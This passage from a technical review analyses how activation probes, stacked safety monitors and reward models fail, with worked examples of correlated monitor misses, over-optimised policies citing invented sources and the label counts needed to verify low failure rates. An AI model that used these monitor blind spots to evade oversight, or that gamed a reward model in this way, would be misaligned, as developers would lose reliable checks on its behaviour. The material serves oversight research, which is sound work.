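If a fraction η of the labels in a balanced test set were wrong at random, no probe could have a measured error below η, whatever model it read. Wu and Wei looked for such a shared floor by fitting two formulas from research on language-model training, each with a constant error term that more labels or a larger model can't reduce. The best-fitting constant was zero on five tasks and at most 0.002 on policy violation, though the uncertainty ranges extended to 0.023 for policy violation and 0.033 for prompt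 injection. Random noise in the test labels therefore explains little of the floors in the table.

The error depends much more on the monitored model. Wu and Wei trained last-token probes on truth judgement at several stages of training for OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. With a million labels each time, the error fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 in the released model. The labels, the model's size and the kind of probe stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from what the model had learned.

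Part of the error floor on truth judgement probably exists because the model never learned some of the facts, such as where an obscure person served, so a probe can't read them from its activations. The sycophancy dataset uses the same facts but keeps only those that a small Qwen2.5 model judged correctly, about one pair in eight, and its floors are much lower. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two datasets also differ in format and a model that answered at random would have passed a quarter of the pairs.

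The restriction to linear rules seems to matter less. Replacing the last-token probe's weighted sum with a small neural network changed AUROC by about 0.001 on average across 13 models. Reading more of the activations helped small models. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher than the last-token probe's on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but the gap was below 0.005 on the two largest.

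Wu and Wei never varied the noise rate, so their design still only partly separates label noise from the limits of the model. Larger models help least on policy violation, where Wu and Wei also suspect the labels are noisiest. Its α is as low as 0.04 in the Gemma-4 family, which means that doubling the model's size lowers the error by about 3%. Noisy labels could explain such a small gain, but the task may also be one where larger models have little advantage. Flipping known fractions of the labels at each model size would help distinguish these explanations.

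Systematic mistakes would be harder to find, because the training and test labels come from the same process. A language model that rechecked the general-harm dataset disagreed with a label in 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because a supposedly harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. Wu and Wei kept these pairs. If about 5% of the "harmful" texts were harmless and indistinguishable from other harmless texts, the probe would misrank them half the time, which would put the floor at about 0.026. The fitted error for the largest model is lower, at 0.009. The checker may have been too strict, or the mild requests may still look worse than harmless ones. The probe may also have learned the dataset creators' standard for harm, including any mistakes they made.

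### More labels or a larger model

Solving the label law for D gives the number of labels needed to reach a target error T:

D = B × (0.5 − T) / (√N × (T − E(N))).

As the target T approaches the floor, the denominator approaches zero and the number of labels needed grows without limit. Reaching a target below the floor requires a better model or probe.

Wu and Wei use parameters times labels as a proxy for the computing needed to pass the training texts through the model. In their worked example, a developer has Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, up to 10,000 labels for each, and a target error of 0.13 on truth judgement. The table adds a sycophancy case from their measured learning curves, with a target error of 0.10.

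| Case | Option | Labels needed | Cost (billions of parameters × labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, predicted | Stay at 7 billion parameters | 14,900 | 113,000 |
| Truth, predicted | Move to 14 billion | 7,230 | 107,000 |
| Sycophancy, measured | Stay at 3 billion | 2,800 | 8,700 |
| Sycophancy, measured | Move to 7 billion | 3,000 | 22,900 |

In the truth case, using the larger model is cheaper. The predicted costs are nearly equal, but Wu and Wei's measurements also support using the larger model. In the sycophancy case, the larger model needs slightly more labels than the smaller one, so adding labels to the smaller model is cheaper whatever a label costs.

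The sycophancy case also shows that these predictions are fragile near the floor. With the constants from the table of tasks, the law predicts that the 3-billion-parameter model needs about 10,900 labels, almost four times the measured number, because its fitted floor of 0.072 is so close to the target. Across 45 choices in which one option cost at least twice as much as the other, the laws correctly identified the cheaper one 33 times.

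The price of a label can change which model size is cheaper. To reach an error of 0.10 on policy violation, the 14-billion-parameter model needed 150,000 labels and the 32-billion-parameter model needed 110,000. The smaller model is cheaper if only computing is counted, but the larger one becomes cheaper once a label costs more than passing one text through a model with about 35 billion parameters, as a human label surely does. However, developers usually attach a probe to the model they are deploying, which already computes the activations. Running a larger model just to read the traffic would add computing costs for every text.

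### When positive examples are scarce

Half of the texts in Wu and Wei's datasets are bad, but in deployment, a million randomly chosen transcripts may contain only about a hundred failures.

Good examples are plentiful, and a simple probe shows how much they can help. Suppose the probe scores texts along the line from the average activations of the good examples to the average of the bad ones. With P bad and M good examples, and the same spread in both groups, the random error in that line has a variance proportional to

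1/P + 1/M.

Five bad and five good examples give 0.4. Five bad and 1,750 good examples give 0.2, the same as ten of each. For this probe, adding any number of good examples helps at most as much as doubling a balanced dataset. Other probes might gain more, because good examples also show how ordinary activations vary.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) measured the gain on two tasks. For spam detection, they trained probes on a 9-billion-parameter model using 1,750 ordinary emails, and also tested them on text messages, which were not in the training data. For honesty, they used a 70-billion-parameter model and 340 honest answers. The table shows how much these probes improved on ones trained with equal numbers of good and bad examples. Recall is the share of bad texts caught when the cut-off flags 1% of good ones.

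| Positive examples | Test | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| 1 to 10 | Honesty | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| 1 to 10 | Spam text messages | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| 50 to 150 | Spam emails | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| 50 to 150 | Honesty | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| 50 to 150 | Spam text messages | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra good examples helped most when bad ones were fewest, but the advantage didn't clearly carry over to text messages. The probes may have learned what ordinary emails look like, which would be little help in recognising ordinary text messages. The figures average the five designs with the highest AUROC at small numbers of positives, so a developer who had to choose a design in advance might do worse.

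Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write new spam emails modelled on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse on average, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were near-copies, and the researchers suspect that the probes began to learn the generator's style. Generating variations on known failures also won't reliably produce a type of failure that nobody has caught.

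Probes on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, though not at every increase in size, which agrees with Wu and Wei's label law. But spam is a simple concept for a language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that success on spam doesn't guarantee success on new and complex forms of misalignment.

### Hard cases missing from the tests

Monitors that are fine-tuned language models also improve as their training data grows from a few hundred labelled agent transcripts to several thousand, quickly at first and then more slowly. Adding examples of unfamiliar kinds of sabotage can help more than adding examples of familiar ones. Several thousand transcripts are too few to show whether these monitors have an error floor.

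The choice of test cases can also hide a floor. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor to predict, from a model's activations after its first output token, whether the finished response would be harmful. It picks out the activations most related to harm, averages those that behave alike, and feeds the averages to a small neural network. Three language models judged each finished response, and the researchers kept only the responses on which all three agreed.

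That rule removes many wrong labels, but it also removes the cases a monitor is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the judges disagree on 20% of responses, and a monitor errs on 5% of the unanimous cases and 35% of the disputed ones. Its error rate is 11% over all responses but 5% on the test.

Other datasets have similar gaps. In part of their policy-violation data, Wu and Wei used the label "no violation" only when no annotator had seen one, and they dropped clauses that only a minority had ticked. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the monitored model itself classified correctly when asked. These choices suit the researchers' purposes, but they probably make the measured error lower than the error on unfiltered traffic.

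ForeSight had the best F1, a score that balances misses against false alarms, in nine of ten tests. When Wang and colleagues trained it on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 fell from 73% to 52% for one monitored model and from 77% to 63% for the other. More labels from the training benchmark might not close that gap, because the test texts come from different sources. The tests also contained few harmful responses. On one benchmark, the published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 94 responses, only one of them harmful. In that case, calling every response safe would have matched ForeSight's accuracy of 98.9%.

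### Do the error rates of stacked monitors multiply?

If each monitor has a floor, a developer might hope to get below it by using several. How far that works depends on how independent their misses are. If each of two monitors misses a share m of failures and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

| Correlation ρ | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
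|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Correlation between two monitors' misses removes more of the benefit of the second monitor when both are good. If each misses 1% of failures and their misses are independent, the pair misses 1/100 as many failures as one monitor alone. With a correlation of 0.1 the pair misses about 1/9 as many, and with 0.3 about 1/3. If each monitor has miss rate m and their misses have correlation ρ, the second monitor misses a share m + ρ(1 − m) of the failures that the first one misses. When ρ is positive, this share is never below ρ, so adding the second monitor can't reduce missed failures by more than a factor of 1/ρ, however low m is.

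Two monitors' misses are correlated when some failures are harder for both to detect. Suppose each monitor misses 55% of the subtle failures, which make up a tenth of the total, and 5% of the rest. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both monitors miss 3.25% of failures, more than three times the 1% expected if their misses were independent overall.

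Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured this overlap in four monitors that read text and three that read the monitored model's activations. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary prompts and tested it on 344 harmful requests that the model didn't reliably refuse.

| Monitors | Ordinary prompts flagged | Harmful requests missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|
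| Best single monitor | 1% | 153 |
| Best pair, flagging if either does | 1.8% | 108 |
| Best single monitor, looser cut-off | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best pair, averaging their scores | 1% | 133 |
| All seven together | 1% | 184 |

The second-best single monitor missed 177 requests. If its misses had been independent of the best monitor's, about 79 requests would have got past both. But every pair of monitors let at least 108 through, so the correlation between these two monitors' misses was at least about 0.34. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses had been independent.

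Most of the apparent gain from pairing monitors came from flagging more prompts. At the same false-alarm rate, the best pair missed only 8 fewer requests than the best single monitor. When Karne held the total false-alarm rate at 1%, flagging a prompt whenever either monitor did never beat the best single monitor, and averaging the two scores helped for only one of the 21 pairs.

The monitors' misses also overlapped with the failures of the model they protect. The monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that the model refused as one that it answered, depending on the monitor and how the requests were phrased. This is evidence against the assumption that a trained policy and its monitor err independently, which the more hopeful predictions for sabotage rely on. Karne's requests are a demanding set, though, and correlations may differ for other kinds of failure.

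Using different inputs does not guarantee that monitors fail independently, since Karne's pairs included monitors that read text alongside monitors that read activations. Monitors trained on the same labels may also fail together for that reason. A developer could estimate the overlap from known failures, but few developers have enough of them. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of failures and the developer has 50 failures to test them on. If their misses are independent, there is a 61% chance that no failure gets past both. If the correlation is 0.3, that chance is still 15%, so finding no shared misses would be weak evidence that the monitors fail independently.

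## Does low average error hold when a policy is optimised against the reward model?

Developers usually measure a reward model's error on responses sampled from the policy before optimisation. Optimisation then favours the responses that score highest, including those that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. These responses can be too rare in the test sample to affect the average error.

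Suppose one response in 200 cites an invented source so convincing that the reward model scores that response above every honest one. Honest responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model scores them all correctly. Responses that cite an invented source have a true reward of 0. The model misranks a pair only when exactly one of the two responses cites an invented source. Such pairs make up 2 × 0.005 × 0.995, or about 1%, of random pairs, so the model's accuracy is about 99%. The developer then uses best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one the model scores highest.

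| Candidates N | Divergence K | Chance that the winner invents a source | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 5% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 39% | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99% | 0.01 |

A little optimisation helps a lot, but with 1,000 candidates the top-scoring response is almost always worthless. If the developer compared two top-scoring responses, each chosen from 100 candidates, exactly one would contain an invented source 48% of the time. The same reward model, applied to these different responses, would therefore misorder 48% of the pairs, up from 1%.

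The second column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy has moved from its starting policy. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the log of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. For best-of-N it is usually taken as log N − (N − 1)/N, with natural logarithms. A policy that produced only responses with invented sources would have raised their share from 1/200 to 1, a divergence of log 200, or 5.3. If the divergence can be as high as K, a policy can put all its probability on any set of responses whose starting probability is at least e^(−K). At K = 10, the policy's whole output could therefore come from responses affected by an error that occurs in only one in 22,000 of the starting policy's responses.

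### A reward that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect with language models. Tracking true preferences throughout optimisation would have taken a very large number of human labels, so the researchers used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised against the proxies with best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. The gold reward at first rose roughly as √K, then stalled or fell, which the researchers called over-optimisation.

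*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) summarises the 2022 results as showing that larger proxy reward models and more training data can reduce overoptimisation. But the 2022 experiments gave no clean formula for the effect of data, so a developer couldn't use them to calculate how much optimisation a given number of comparisons would support.

### How one unlucky comparison can mislead a policy

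*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and rewards are bounded, the usual fit to n comparisons estimates the reward gaps between compared responses with a root-mean-square error of order √(d/n), so average error goes to zero as n grows. But a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated reward can remain bad however large n is.

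Their proof uses four responses. To put words to its numbers, suppose an invented quotation is worth −1 and good organisation is worth 0.1.

| Response | True reward | Fitted score after one unlucky label |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation, well organised | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| Invented quotation, badly organised | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| No quotation, badly organised | 0 | 0 |
| No quotation, well organised | 0.1 | 0.1 |

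All but one of the n comparisons are between the two responses with invented quotations, so they provide information about the value of organisation but not about quotations. The remaining comparison is between a badly organised response with an invented quotation and a badly organised one without. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labeller prefers the response with the invented quotation 27% of the time. When that happens, the fit gives invented quotations the largest positive weight the bound allows. The policy then chooses the first response, which is worth 1.0 less than the best one.

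Adding more comparisons between the two responses with invented quotations does not reduce the 27% chance or the loss. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n above 1. This loss is hard to detect from the average error, because the estimated gap is badly wrong on only one pair in n. With 10,000 comparisons, that pair adds 0.0006 to the mean squared error.

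Pessimism remedies this by ranking responses by a lower confidence bound on their reward instead of the best estimate. The bound subtracts a penalty, which is larger when fewer comparisons bear on a response's features. A valid lower bound can't exceed the true reward, so the well-organised invented quotation gets at most −0.9. The best response's reward depends only on the value of organisation, which n − 1 comparisons measure, so its penalty shrinks as 1/√n. Until that penalty falls below 0.1, the policy may choose the third response, whose reward is only 0.1 lower than the best response's.

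The best response never appears in a comparison. The data nevertheless cover it, because comparisons of other responses measure the feature it relies on. Zhu and colleagues express coverage as a number Λ, which is large when few comparisons measure the features of the best policy's responses. The pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times

Λ × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

with probability 1 − δ, and on the hardest problems with a given Λ, no method can improve on the rate Λ√(d/n) by more than a constant factor. Doubling Λ therefore takes four times as many comparisons to offset. Pessimism needs the data to cover good responses but not every bad one.

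For a neural network, developers can't compute this confidence bound directly. Zhu and colleagues suggest a rough substitute, which is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, as OpenAI did when training InstructGPT. Pessimism also protects only against errors caused by gaps in the data. If labellers share a mistake, collecting more comparisons tightens the bound around the wrong value.

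Unlimited data may not be enough when the reward model can't represent the true reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the model that best fits the starting policy's responses is then generally not the one that best fits the optimised policy's. Suppose quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, but the reward model can only represent straight lines. A perfect fit to answers of 100 to 200 words slopes upwards, and a policy optimised against it will write 1,000-word answers.

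### What test error guarantees about regret

Regret is the true reward of a good comparison policy minus the true reward of the policy the developer ends up with. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how large it can be when the reward model has a given test error. For one prompt, let ε² be the mean squared error of the scores on the starting policy's responses. Coverage now means

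C = average, over the comparison policy's responses, of (their probability under that policy / their probability under the starting policy).

A comparison policy that concentrates evenly on one thousandth of the starting policy's responses has C = 1,000. The theorem takes any limit C* on coverage, from 16 up to the largest value that the starting policy allows. For any method of choosing a response, there is then a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error ε² and a comparison policy with coverage at most C* for which

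regret ≥ ¼ × √(C* × ε²).

With rewards between 0 and 1, a typical error ε of 0.01 and C* = 1,600, the regret can be at least 0.1, ten times the typical error. The square root arises because the error can be concentrated on the few responses that matter. An error of size Δ on a fraction q of responses adds qΔ² to the mean squared error, so if q is 1/1,600, Δ can be as large as 0.4.

This is a worst-case result, and a reward model whose errors lie elsewhere may do much better. But a developer can't tell from the test error alone which case applies. Lowering the test error still helps, because for fixed coverage the best achievable regret is proportional to ε.

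Best-of-N doesn't always achieve that. For rewards between 0 and 1 and N large enough compared with C, Huang and colleagues bound its regret by a constant times

C × log(1/ε) / N + √N × ε.

As N grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, but the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates. Even with the best choice of N, worst-case regret falls only as ε^(2/3). If the squared error falls as 1/n, as in the linear model, cutting regret tenfold takes 1,000 times as many labels with best-of-N, compared with 100 times as many with an optimal method. This disadvantage largely disappears if the comparison policy never raises any response's probability by more than a moderate factor.

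Huang and colleagues' optimal method applies pessimism when choosing among sampled responses. It aims to produce each response with probability

starting probability × max(0, score − c) / τ,

where τ sets the degree of caution and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. This limits the increase in any response's probability to a factor of about 1/τ, so a rare response can't take over just because its score is too high. In the example with invented sources, τ = 0.1 gives an average true reward of 0.83 with 2% invented sources, however many candidates the developer draws. Best-of-10 does slightly better there, but the developer would have to know that 10 was about right and 100 was far too many. The best τ also depends on quantities that a developer may not know, though a poor choice doesn't get worse as the number of candidates grows.

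Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose and then fell as N increased in best-of-N. With the pessimistic method, accuracy did not fall.

Even a reward model that ranks every response correctly can train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that policy-gradient training is slow if the reward model gives the policy's usual responses nearly equal scores. If the scores differ by only 0.001, for example, the policy has little to learn from. A less accurate model with wider gaps between scores may raise the true reward faster, and which model works best depends on the starting policy.

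### How much reward M comparisons can buy

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, supplies the missing link between the amount of preference data and useful optimisation. In its theoretical model, each possible response has an independent reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (not the logistic function here). Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. The developer chooses M pairs to compare without knowing their rewards, and the policy then picks a relevant response within a divergence budget of K. Its average gain over μ satisfies

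gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The term with M comes from counting responses. Each comparison involves two responses, so M comparisons include at most 2M. The labels provide no information about any other response, whose expected reward is still μ, so choosing one gains nothing on average. Only about 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. The policy can do no better than it would by knowing the exact reward of each of these and choosing the highest.

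It remains to bound the best of N normal draws. Write Z for the largest amount by which any of the N rewards exceeds μ. For any t > 0, e^(tZ) is at most the sum of the N separate exponentials, and each of those averages e^(t²σ²/2). Because the exponential function is convex, e raised to t times the average of Z is at most the average of e^(tZ). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

average of Z ≤ (log N)/t + tσ²/2.

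The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log N). Replacing N with 1 + 2pM gives the bound. The 1 accounts for the option of picking an unlabelled response, which has no expected gain.

The proof of the part involving K is similar. For any quantity f, the average under a new policy is at most the new policy's KL divergence from the starting policy plus the log of the average of e^f under the starting policy. We take f to be t times the reward's excess over μ. The starting policy picks responses without regard to reward, so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t to minimise this bound gives σ√(2K).

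With no limit on K, the bound grows slowly with the number of comparisons.

| Comparisons M | Bound if p = 1 | Bound if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8σ | 2.3σ |
| 300,000 | 5.2σ | 4.2σ |
| 150 million | 6.2σ | 5.5σ |

At p = 1, the first 500-fold increase in comparisons multiplies the bound by 1.4, and the next multiplies it by 1.2. If each comparison is relevant to fewer prompts, the early increases help more, because 600 comparisons then provide very few useful candidates.

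The policy's reward grows slowly because exceptionally good responses are rare, even when the policy has perfect knowledge of every response it has labels for, as the proof assumes. A developer could therefore remove nearly all of a reward model's errors and see only a modest rise in the policy's reward. This means the law can't be compared directly with the rates at which an overseer's error falls.

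The researchers also show that a policy can come close to the bound. The developer picks about √(2M) responses, compares every pair once and ranks each response by its share of wins. With 300,000 comparisons, that is 774 responses, each compared 773 times. When K and p√(2M) are both large, the gain is about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. Bradley-Terry noise in the labels does not change this limit, because the errors average out over each response's comparisons.

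The result suggests a divergence budget of about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies raising the budget by only 2.3.

### Testing the law with a gold reward model

The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The full training set had 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs of responses to each. The researchers increased the number of training pairs, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so the larger datasets also covered more subjects. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 sampled responses to each.

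For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same 8,192 responses in proportion to e raised to a multiple of the proxy score. This approximates the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They fitted four curves, each with two free constants, to the results for ten values of M. The table gives R², the share of variation each curve explains.

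| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | exact | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
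| 1.7 billion | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

With exact labels, √(log M) also fitted best for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy (0.989 with both methods) and for the 4-billion-parameter proxy with best-of-N (0.972).

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is much weaker. With the smallest proxy, log M fitted slightly better in both noisy runs. The difference between the two fits was never statistically significant for that proxy, but it was significant for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The choice makes little practical difference for now. If M grew another thousandfold beyond 300,000, the √(log M) curve would add 0.85 times the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000, and the log M curve would add 1.1 times that improvement.

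In the noisy runs, the researchers drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The trend still held, though the fit was somewhat looser. They suspect noisy data need more comparisons before the predicted curve appears clearly. These reversals were random and most likely on close pairs, so the runs give no evidence about mistakes that all labellers share.

Several features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to real training. The gold model defines the truth, so the experiment can't show whether human labels would lead a policy towards responses that people wrongly approve of. Best-of-N and tilting select from responses that the starting policy already produces, and 8,192 candidates correspond to a K of only 8.0. Reinforcement learning can make a policy produce responses too rare to appear in such a sample, and the proxy's errors may be worse on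 those responses. The researchers also used gold rewards on the test prompts to find the best N, and a developer without a gold model could easily stop too early or too late.

The theory also fits the experiment less directly than the high R² values suggest. It assumes that rewards are independent, so a label on one response gives no information about any other. But the test prompts were new, so the proxies could improve on them only by generalising from labelled responses to unlabelled ones. The parameter p stands in for this effect, but the theory doesn't explain how the generalisation arises. The gold rewards were also not normally distributed on the four prompts for which the researchers plotted them. All four distributions had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

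### Fresh labels on the optimised policy's outputs

The theory assumes that the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance. A developer can instead optimise for a while, collect labels on the new policy's responses, retrain the reward model and continue. In the example with invented sources, 50 random pairs from the starting policy would include, on average, 0.5 pairs that expose the reward model's error, while 50 pairs of best-of-100 winners would include about 24. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues more generally that a fixed dataset's coverage limits learning, so efficient learning requires collecting new comparisons along the way.

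The 2022 study of over-optimisation estimated the benefit from its fitted curve for reinforcement learning. With d = √K, the gold reward follows

d × (a − b log d),

where a and b are fitted constants. Suppose the developer splits the distance d into k equal rounds and relabels between them. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the total is d × (a − b log d + b log k), which is b × d × log k higher. Going from one round to three therefore helps as much as going from three to nine. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds against a gold model. Over-optimisation diminished from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, though it left less freedom to optimise.

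Updating after every small batch may help much more. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind, using a separate, larger reward model to simulate human choices. They updated both the policy and its reward model after each batch of 64 choices. To select informative comparisons, they added 100 small networks to the reward model, sampled 16 responses to each prompt, and requested a label on the pair for which those networks' predictions differed most. Earlier online methods collapsed after a number of batches. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

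With fewer than 20,000 choices, the resulting policy matched one trained on 200,000 choices between the starting policy's responses. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices would match a billion collected that second way. This thousandfold reduction is much less certain than the tenfold one because it comes from extending two fitted curves far beyond the 200,000 training prompts.

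If rewards were independent, choosing comparisons adaptively would not by itself beat the √(log M) bound, because each newly compared response would still be a fresh draw from the same distribution. The saving has to come from two effects that theory leaves out. Labels on one response help the reward model judge similar ones, and an improved policy supplies better responses to compare.

In this experiment, the same simulator supplied the training labels and judged the final policies, so its labels were correct by definition, apart from random noise. But human labellers who approve of convincing invented sources in the original data would probably approve of them again in the new data, so each new round of labels would reward the policy for inventing more.

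## How many labels does it take to verify a low failure rate?

An overseer can reach a low failure rate long before its developer can show that it has. Suppose a probe learns to detect sabotage from about a thousand labels, because the monitored model already represents sabotage clearly, and it errs on one transcript in 100,000. A test on another thousand labelled transcripts would probably find no mistakes, but the same would be true if the probe erred on one in 5,000. The task and what the model already represents affect how many labels training needs, but the number needed for verification depends mainly on the failure rate the developer wants to show.

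In this section, a failure is a wrong verdict by an overseer or, when the AI system itself is being tested, a bad response. The arithmetic is the same for both.

### No failures in n tests

If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is

(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn).

If a system's failure rate is p = 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is at most e^(−3), or about 5%. A developer who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 correctly labelled tests with no failures. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/n, so the same claim takes about 46,000.

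The rule of three is the finite-class learning bound, (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n, for a class with only one rule. A test needs fewer labels because it checks one rule, while training has to eliminate every bad rule in the class. With d = 1,000 and a target of 1 in 10,000, training needs around 10 million labels in the worst case, over 300 times as many as the test. Training can need far fewer than that, but a random test can't use fewer than the rule of three requires.

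The bound of about 3/n holds only if the developer chose the overseer before seeing the test results. If the developer picks the best of 20 candidates on the same test, the bound doubles to about 6/n. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about choosing a model to label test cases, and recommends a separate validation set or a statistical correction.

To pass the test reliably, an overseer has to be much better than the claim.

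| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 30,000 tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1 million | 97% |

A developer who wants to allow for one failure has to plan about 47,000 tests, and allowing for two takes 63,000.

The tests also have to be independent. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure that uses a few trusted labels to decide whether to correct a language model's judgements for a bias, such as a preference for elaborate answers. It never wrongly applied the correction in 6,000 decisions. If those decisions were independent, the rule of three would put the rate of such mistakes below 0.05%, but Xu and colleagues claim only that it is at most 6%. That is about the limit that 50 independent tests would support, and the 6,000 decisions came from a study with only 48 pools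 of judgements. Testing 30,000 variations on 50 jailbreak prompts may likewise provide little more evidence than 50 tests.

### Misses on rare behaviour

If an AI system misbehaves in one of every 10,000 transcripts, a monitor that never flags anything has an error rate of only 1 in 10,000. The measure that matters is the miss rate, the share of bad transcripts that the monitor passes. Only bad transcripts help estimate it, and a random sample of 30,000 transcripts would contain about three bad ones.

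| Miss rate to be shown | Bad transcripts needed, all caught | Random transcripts to label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 300,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 3 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300 million |

Checking only the transcripts that the monitor flags would save most of this work, but the misses are all among the others.

A developer can instead construct bad transcripts, for example by instructing a model to sabotage a task. If the monitor catches all of 300 staged cases, its miss rate on cases like these is below 1%, and nobody has to search through 3 million transcripts. The cost is that the bound applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour the developer thought of. If a share u of real misbehaviour is of other kinds, the overall miss rate could be as high as

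0.01 × (1 − u) + u.

With u = 10%, that is 10.9%. Staging 30,000 cases instead of 300 would lower it only to 10.0%. Few developers have many real cases to use instead, and this shortage also makes training difficult.

The developer can also use a cheap screen to choose which real transcripts to label. Suppose the screen picks out 1% of transcripts, and these contain 90% of the misbehaviour. About 0.9% of the selected transcripts are then bad, so finding 300 bad ones takes about 33,000 labels instead of 3 million. The other 99% of transcripts contain the remaining bad ones, at a rate of about 1 in 99,000. To account for these, the developer has to sample the unselected transcripts at a known rate and weight the results accordingly. If the sample takes one transcript in 1,000, each miss found there counts as 1,000 misses. The estimate is then correct on average but varies widely between samples,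 because a sample of ordinary size will usually contain no misses. The monitor may also miss the same cases as the screen, as Karne's monitors often did.

Kim (2026) develops a related design in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. A language model rates every case, and people rate a subsample drawn more heavily from the kinds of case where the model predicts human ratings poorly. Because the researcher sets the selection probabilities, the estimate remains valid even if the model's ratings are poor.

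### How wrong test labels hide a small rate

The rule of three assumes correct labels. With tens of thousands of cases to label, a developer may well use a model judge, meaning a language model that labels the test cases. If the judge misses a share m of failures and wrongly flags a share f of good cases, the observed failure rate is

q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

The table uses a fairly accurate judge, with m = 5% and f = 1%.

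| True failure rate p | Observed rate q |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% |
| 1% | 1.94% |
| 10% | 10.4% |

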